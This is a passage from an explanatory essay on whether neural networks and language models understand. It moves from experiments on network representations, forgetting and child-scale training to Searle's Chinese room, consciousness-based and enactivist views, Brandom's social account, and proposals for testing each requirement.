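If a system's history matters mainly because of its effects inside the system, we need to know how large those effects are. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that drew the same picture of a skull but had acquired the ability in very different ways.

The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors picked the ones they liked from 15 at a time, and the program made variations of those. Each picture came from its own small network, which took a pixel's position as input and gave its colour as output. No one had set out to make the skull. The network's ancestors first produced a symmetrical shape, then something like a face, and eventually the skull.

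Kumar and colleagues built the second network from a version of the first one's layout, gave it random weights, and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull. Its picture looked identical to the first network's.

The researchers could display each unit's activity as a picture. In the bred network, symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the face didn't match until the final layer, so the network had built up each half separately. When the researchers gradually changed certain individual weights in the bred network, the skull opened its mouth or winked. In the trained network, changing a weight only distorted the picture.

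Each network's picture shows everything the network does, because the network's only inputs are pixel positions and its only outputs are their colours. Even testing every position couldn't have distinguished the two networks. The researchers found differences only when they looked inside the networks or tried to change them.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because changing one thing disturbs others. They suspect the same may be true of large models, partly because those models learn everything at once. A pupil learns arithmetic before calculus, but a language model is trained on both from the start and may develop a separate, makeshift kind of arithmetic for calculus.

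Their evidence from large models is much thinner. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both. In 2025 ChatGPT's image generator could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. These examples are consistent with separate mechanisms for one concept, but they don't establish that hypothesis. GPT-4's improvement doesn't refute it either, because a fractured network can give perfect answers, which makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour alone.

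The skull experiment has other limits. The networks were tiny, and each learned only one picture. A network trained on thousands of skulls might have learned to represent symmetry once, because that takes less capacity than representing it repeatedly. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether more data would have this effect. They examined only three pictures in detail, all striking successes from a website where visitors kept whatever they found appealing. The bred network didn't learn like a child either. It had no body and no conversations, and it can't recognise a skull. The comparison shows that a system's history can affect how it is organised, but not that only a human history produces good organisation.

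### Changing one part without spoiling the rest

In the earlier dinner example, a child who learned where forks go didn't forget about spoons. Neural networks often lose old knowledge when they train on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether well-organised networks forget less.

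Their simplest example is a network that computes the size of a number regardless of its sign:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Lehman and Stanley built one network by hand to compute a number's absolute value, which is 3 for both 3 and −3. They designed it so that changing a single later weight would make the graph steeper or flatter on both sides at once. They trained other networks to produce the same results from examples. Then they retrained all the networks on positive numbers only, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and raising it again, 20 times. At the end, the hand-built network still gave nearly correct results for negative numbers, while the others had become much worse.

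They similarly retrained each skull network to open and close the skull's mouth, using only the pixels around it. After 30 rounds, the bred network still drew the rest of the face well, while the conventionally trained one had spoiled it. But good organisation helped only with changes that suited it. When they retrained the networks to paint an X on one side of the skull, both kinds forgot a great deal.

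Conventional training can also produce better organisation if someone specifies the structure to look for. Lehman and Stanley tested this with a picture of a butterfly, adding a penalty during the original training that pushed the network towards processing the left and right sides alike internally. This reduced later forgetting by 47%. A penalty for the wrong kind of symmetry made forgetting worse.

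The networks are small, and the researchers had to know the useful regularity in advance. But the result counts against the idea that a system's origins determine what it can become. The butterfly network had no human history and no breeder who favoured symmetry, yet it became harder to damage once its internal organisation improved.

### Training on as many words as a child hears

Researchers can also make a model's training more like a child's experience and see what changes. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, they compete to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. In the first year, some entries outperformed leading large language models on tests of grammar and language understanding. Models can therefore learn much of what they learn about language without trillions of words.

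The models still didn't learn like children. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the first year's training text was of a kind a child might plausibly encounter, and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the standard rules also let a model train on its text ten times, so a model in the larger category can train on a billion words, counting repeats.

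Making the training more childlike has helped less than one might expect. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that new network designs and training objectives worked best, while ordering the text from easy to hard was popular but less effective. This counts against the suggestion that language models would organise their knowledge better if they were trained on arithmetic before calculus, though easy sentences may be the wrong place to start. A participant's account in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) is more positive about borrowing from how people acquire language. The title of *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) suggests that adding conversation isn't a simple solution either.

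Most of these tests measure what a model has learned, not whether it learned as a child does. The 2026 tests, which *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes, also compare models with people. They check whether a model gives low probability to the words that slow readers down, and whether it learns words in roughly the order that children do. A model could do well on these and still have learned about cups only from text. BabyLM now lets competitors in the main categories use pictures paired with text, which should help to show how much a small model gains from the pictures.

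In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, including Lake, had already tried this with the experience of a single child. The boy wore a camera on his head for short periods between the ages of about 6 and 25 months. The researchers trained a network on 61 hours of this video, together with transcripts of what people said at the time. They then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four pictures from the child's world. It chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It also had some success with pictures of objects the child had never seen.

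The network learned from about 1% of the boy's waking hours, with no body and no special mechanism for learning language. This is good evidence that a learner can begin to connect common nouns with things without acting on them. But the network can do far less than a two-year-old, and *The BabyVLM Workshop*, part of the 2026 NeurIPS machine learning conference, still treats the gap between infants and models that learn from both pictures and words as an open problem.

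The network also benefited from actions that it couldn't perform. The boy turned his head towards whatever interested him and picked things up, and adults often named what he was looking at. His behaviour had already selected much of what was worth learning, so the experiment doesn't show how well the network would have learned from a camera that nobody was directing.

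## Whether understanding requires consciousness or intention

Some philosophers would deny that a network understood the word "ball" even if engineers gave it a body, let it point its own camera and raised it among people for two years. They think that understanding requires conscious experience, or a living body with needs, or a place among people who hold one another accountable for what they say. The most famous argument that a program alone can't produce understanding is about a man who doesn't know Chinese.

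### A man with a rule book

In the 1970s Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but such a program could answer that he didn't, because it had stored information about what happens in restaurants. Searle (1980) denied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that such a program understood anything.

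Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and some rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to others, identifying every symbol by its shape. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, but he doesn't know this. His answers become as good as a native speaker's, and to the people outside they look as good as the answers he gives about stories in English. He understands the English stories, but he doesn't even know that the Chinese story mentions a hamburger.

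Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument in numbered premises:

1. Computer programs are formal. They operate on symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Operating on symbols is neither the same as having such contents nor enough to produce them.

Searle concludes that running a program is not enough to have a mind. The Chinese room supports his third premise, that manipulating symbols is not enough to understand them, because the man has everything a program could give him and still doesn't know what the symbols mean. Searle adds that the symbols alone don't determine what they mean. The man could treat them as chess moves, and someone looking through the window could read them as stock market predictions.

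Searle says that brains are machines that think, and he leaves open whether silicon chips could think too. He argues against the claim that the right program is enough for thought, whatever it runs on. From a fourth premise, that brains cause minds, he infers that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. But we can't tell from this which powers those are.

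### Moving the room into the man's head

According to the systems reply, the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Searle also objects that if a suitable input, output and program were enough for understanding, a stomach might understand too, since one can describe digestion as processing information.

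In his first answer, Searle assumes that a person must understand whatever a system inside him understands. But someone who carried out a chess program's calculations in his head could beat a strong player without knowing that he was playing chess. Searle could say that winning is only behaviour, and that the system the man has memorised still has no idea what a hamburger is. His opponents dispute the second claim, though he can fairly object that they infer understanding from good answers alone. Neither the man's ignorance nor the quality of the system's answers shows whether the system understands.

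Others reply that a computer in a robot, with a camera and moving limbs, would understand its symbols. Searle thinks they concede that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot, handling Chinese symbols without knowing that some come from the camera and others move the legs. But on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, what an internal state is about depends on the information it carries and on why training kept it, and Searle's ignorance of the camera affects neither.

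A third group proposes simulating every synapse of a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines the man doing this with water pipes, opening and closing valves according to the rules, and concludes that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that a simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce a mind, just as a simulated stomach can't digest a pizza. Like Vallor's mirror, this comparison needs a reason to think that understanding can't be copied the way a calculation can.

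Searle concedes that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to credit it with a mind until we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. He therefore agrees with Cappelen and Dever that good conversation is evidence of understanding, but thinks that knowing how the system works can cancel that evidence.

### Does a language model follow a rule book?

The journalist Robert Wright argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* that language models have made Searle's argument obsolete. He imagines a map of animals with deadliness on one axis and speed on the other. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The distances are:

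rattlesnake to scorpion = √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2

rattlesnake to tiger = √(2² + 7²) ≈ 7.3

On this map, a rattlesnake is closer to a scorpion than to a tiger. During training, a language model builds a similar map with thousands of dimensions, then uses it to produce replies. Wright says that Searle's rule book contains no such map, only rules for turning one string of symbols into another. Wright anticipates the objection that a map of words relates them only to one another. He answers that newer models also process images, so someone can point a phone at an apple and ask what it is.

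A defender of Searle can accept nearly all of this. The room held more than Wright suggests, because the first batch of Chinese writing stood for Schank's stored information about restaurants. Searle also said that his argument didn't depend on the details of the program, so a rule book could include a model's vectors and instructions for multiplying them. In 1990 Searle imagined a gym full of men who know no Chinese and who each do the work of part of a neural network. A camera only supplies more numbers, as it did in the robot.

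Wright's argument therefore depends on his definition of understanding. By his definition, a system understands if it uses information structures that function like those the human brain relies on when it understands. Searle would reject this definition because he thinks understanding depends on the brain's physical powers, not the pattern of its processing.

But Searle's argument loses some of its force if the man in the room is running a language model. Producing one token takes roughly one multiplication for each of the model's weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, a man who did one multiplication per second without sleeping would need about 250 years per token. He couldn't tell whether the calculation as a whole kept track of the hamburger, so his failure to notice any understanding is weak evidence that there is none. Searle can reply that speed is irrelevant to the logic. But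 then he can't use the man's experience to support his third premise, which he says is at one level "true by definition". We can't learn from a definition whether the structures that researchers have found inside networks are about anything.

Searle says that programs lack "intentionality". In philosophy, this means being *about* something, which is broader than intending to do something, such as the communicative intent that Bender and Koller require. Searle's 1980 paper does mention consciousness, contrary to Wright's claim, but only in passing. By 2010, he was describing the Chinese room as an argument about both consciousness and intentionality. The argument doesn't settle the separate question of whether a state can be about something without any connection to consciousness.

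### Grasping as a conscious act

Someone who has never seen colours may believe that ripe tomatoes are red. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, says that this person does not grasp that fact. He compares two explanations of the difference between believing and grasping. According to the inferential theory, grasping a fact means having a thought that plays the right part in one's reasoning. According to the phenomenal theory, which he prefers, grasping is a matter of conscious experience.

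Bourget's later examples in *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding* involve the senses less directly. He writes that everyone knows life is short, but most of us don't fully grasp it. People who do may reconsider how they spend their time. In *Why Mary Left Her Room*, philosopher Michaela McSweeney also treats grasping as a conscious act, in which a person matches what they are thinking about with what they are experiencing. For example, someone who has read about a cathedral for years might walk in and recognise it as the thing they had been thinking about.

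Chen and colleagues give a case that makes this view attractive. One can know that the Sun is 1.3 million times the size of the Earth and still be surprised by a scale model. The figure compares volumes, so the widths differ by its cube root:

∛1,300,000 ≈ 109

If a bowling ball 22 centimetres wide stands for the Sun, the Earth is a small peppercorn, 2 millimetres across. Seeing the two side by side seems to add something to knowing the numbers. The scale model also makes some inferences easier, such as how many Earths would fit in a row across the Sun. An inferential theorist can say that this ease of inference is what the viewer gains. On this view, someone who grasps that life is short likewise draws different conclusions than someone who merely believes it.

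Bourget answers, in a passage Stephen Downes quotes from the later work, that experience affects how we reason because we are wired that way, and that consciousness is the most powerful form of mental activity. That could explain why people who grasp a fact also reason better with it. But if the link comes from human wiring, a system with different wiring might reason just as well without the experience. Bourget would say that such a system still didn't grasp anything, but that lack of grasp would then make no difference to its reasoning.

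### Understanding without awareness

Much of the process of understanding happens without people noticing it. Anyone who reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" knows at once that "it" is the trophy. Few readers are aware of having ruled out the suitcase, though doing so takes some knowledge of how objects fit inside each other. People can also be wrong about whether they understand. Many feel sure they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to draw one. Chen and colleagues note that this unreliability is a problem for any account that bases understanding on the feeling of understanding.

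Kemmerer (2015), in *Are we ever aware of concepts?*, discusses an old debate about whether concepts themselves ever become conscious. If people are aware only of the words, images and feelings that accompany a concept, they use the concept itself unconsciously, and their conscious experience is poor evidence of understanding.

None of this shows that a system with no experience could understand. In every human example, the unnoticed processing happens in a conscious person, who becomes conscious that the trophy is too big. According to Wright, Searle seems to have thought that an unconscious state could be about something only if it could become conscious. The reader's unnoticed inference about the suitcase might meet that condition, but a state in a system that is never conscious could not.

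*Understanding without Consciousness*, a February 2026 paper by Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, defends the stronger claim that language models understand without experience. It separates the structure of meaning from conscious access to it. Its main example is the mathematical idea of a group, which Évariste Galois helped to create. Once defined, groups had properties that nobody had yet thought of and that later mathematicians could discover. The paper argues from this that meaning has a structure that doesn't depend on anyone being aware of it, and that language models work with that structure.

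The example supports only part of their claim. Facts about groups may hold when nobody is thinking about them, but it doesn't follow that something can understand those facts without being conscious. Their other argument draws on quantum cognition, which uses the mathematics of quantum physics to describe how context changes the meanings of combined concepts. They find that this mathematics fits text from both people and models, but a model trained to reproduce human text would probably show the same statistics whether or not it understood the text.

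In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) argues that consciousness isn't enough for understanding. He imagines someone copying Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, but doesn't know what the signs mean. So even a conscious language model with goals might not understand its own output.

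This is right, but it doesn't refute Bourget, who doesn't claim that every kind of experience is enough for understanding. The copier experiences the shapes of the signs, not what they stand for. He also intends to draw a bird but doesn't intend to say anything by drawing it, so showing that a model pursues goals wouldn't show that it means anything by what it writes.

Krzanowski thinks understanding requires commitment, by which he means that a system has beliefs that can be right or wrong *for the system itself*, responds to reasons, and can in principle recognise its own mistakes. He denies that language models meet this condition, mostly because their training rewards probable text rather than true text. Inferring this from the training objective is an instance of the redescription fallacy. The inference is even weaker for reasoning models, which can find and correct errors in their own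 work. Krzanowski could reply that these models correct errors only because developers rewarded them for doing so, and that being wrong doesn't matter to them.

### Something to lose

The philosophers Alva Noë and Evan Thompson argue that models lack understanding because nothing matters to a model. With Goddu, they compared language models to maps, which serve the purposes of the people who use them. Their view, often called enactivism, holds that meaning begins with very simple organisms. In *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson describes bacteria that swim towards sugar. Sugar would be a molecule without them, but it is food only for something that needs it. A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself or die, so some things in its surroundings are good for it and others bad. On this view, human understanding is a far more elaborate form of the same activity. Noë adds that people don't just follow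 the rules of a language but also argue about them, play with them and resist them, because they care how things go.

This view can explain how something could be wrong *for* a system, a question Krzanowski leaves open. A bacterium that swims the wrong way is itself worse off, whereas a language model that predicts the wrong word has a higher loss, which only its developers have reason to care about.

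Having something at stake is clearly not enough for understanding, since bacteria have their survival at stake but don't understand chemistry. It is also hard to show that a stake is necessary. A person too ill to care whether they live can still understand a train timetable. Enactivists can answer that the person's body is still keeping itself alive. But then the stake belongs to the body's cells, and enactivists have to explain how the cells' needs contribute to understanding the timetable. This is easier to explain for words such as "hunger" or "danger".

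### Answering for what one says

The philosopher Robert Brandom sees understanding as social. He gives the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it doesn't have the concept of red, because it doesn't treat "That's red" as a reason for "That's coloured" or as ruling out "That's green".

According to Brandom, anyone who makes a claim takes on a commitment. An engineer who says that a bridge is safe also commits herself to the claim that it can carry a lorry. Others may ask for her reasons, rely on her word and object if she later warns lorries to stay off. Speakers keep track of what they and others have committed themselves to and are entitled to say. A commitment is therefore a standing that people give one another, a little like being in debt, and someone who examined only the engineer's brain wouldn't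 find it.

If this is right, looking inside a language model could never fully settle whether it understands. But standing can't be enough on its own. If a parliament made chatbots legally answerable for their statements, the models' weights would not change, and it would be strange if the models began to understand when the law took effect. As Brandom's parrot suggests, a participant must also be able to work out what follows from its claims and what would undermine them. Language models can already do some of this. They mostly lack standing, since users who catch a chatbot in a false claim complain to the company.

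### An encyclical and a stylebook

Pope Leo XIV included versions of these requirements in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in 2026. As Ford (2026) reports in *What should AI be to us?*, the Pope wrote that AI systems have no experiences or bodies, don't mature through relationships, and "do not know from within what love, work, friendship ...". The words "from within" make this claim narrower than a denial of all understanding, because it leaves open the possibility that a system knows a good deal about friendship from outside.

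The Associated Press, whose stylebook many journalists follow, makes a broader claim. Ford quotes its rule that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and that writers should avoid language that gives them human characteristics. Nicole Meir's AP announcement, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, had already advised journalists to avoid such language.

When AP posted the rule on X in September, several people who work for AI companies objected, as Landymore reported in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown Because the Associated Press Stylebook Clarifies* (2026). Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style guide should make confident metaphysical claims. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving, and said that people often use such words without meaning them literally.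 Dean Ball of OpenAI replied that AIs "clearly think and understand", and that a definition of thinking must be wrong if it excludes systems able to solve Millennium Problems, some of the hardest in mathematics.

Ball's argument is strong if understanding is an ability, but solving a mathematical problem has no obvious bearing on whether a system feels or wants anything. AP's sentence errs in the opposite direction by treating four verbs as if the evidence on each were the same. A newspaper could have a good reason to avoid "the chatbot understands", such as the risk that readers will trust the chatbot too much. That reason would hold even if the chatbot did understand, so the rule doesn't depend on AP's accompanying claim.

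### Which requirements an experiment could test

Experience is the hardest requirement to test. Chen and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted account of subjective experience or way of measuring it. A model's own reports are little help, because its training text includes many people's descriptions of their experiences. Ford attended a September 2026 conference on AI consciousness where, in an informal poll, nobody denied that current systems might have experiences. The poll is better evidence about who attends such conferences than about the systems. Ford also mentions research suggesting that language models can access and use some of their internal states but not others. Researchers can test for this kind of access by changing a state and checking whether the model reports or uses the change, but such access is not the same as feeling.

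Experiments on people can test whether all processing of meaning is conscious. Psychologists can show someone a word too briefly for them to notice it, then check whether its meaning affects what they do next. If it does, that is evidence that people process some meaning unconsciously, but it could still be true that only conscious beings understand.

Searle says that whether other materials could produce a mind is an empirical question, like whether other chemicals could carry out photosynthesis. But a chemist can check for photosynthesis by measuring sugar and oxygen. Searle accepts neither a system's answers nor the pattern of its internal processing as proof of understanding, and he doesn't say what else to measure.

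Engineers could partly test whether understanding requires having something at stake by building two robots with the same network and giving only one of them a battery to keep charged and parts to protect. If that robot learned what "danger" means from fewer examples than the other, needs would be useful for learning the concept. But if the other robot eventually used the word just as well, the experiment couldn't show that it had failed to understand the word.

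Researchers can test part of Brandom's requirement. They could have a model describe an invented bridge and draw conclusions from the description, such as that the bridge is older than a nearby dam and too weak for lorries. Later they would give it good evidence that the bridge was built 20 years after the date it had relied on. A model that keeps track of its commitments should withdraw the claim about the dam without being asked, keep the claim about lorries unless that also depended on the date, and defend both decisions if challenged. If it did this reliably with unfamiliar subjects, it would have the ability that the parrot lacks. People would still have to decide whether they should hold the model to its word, which no further test of the model could settle.
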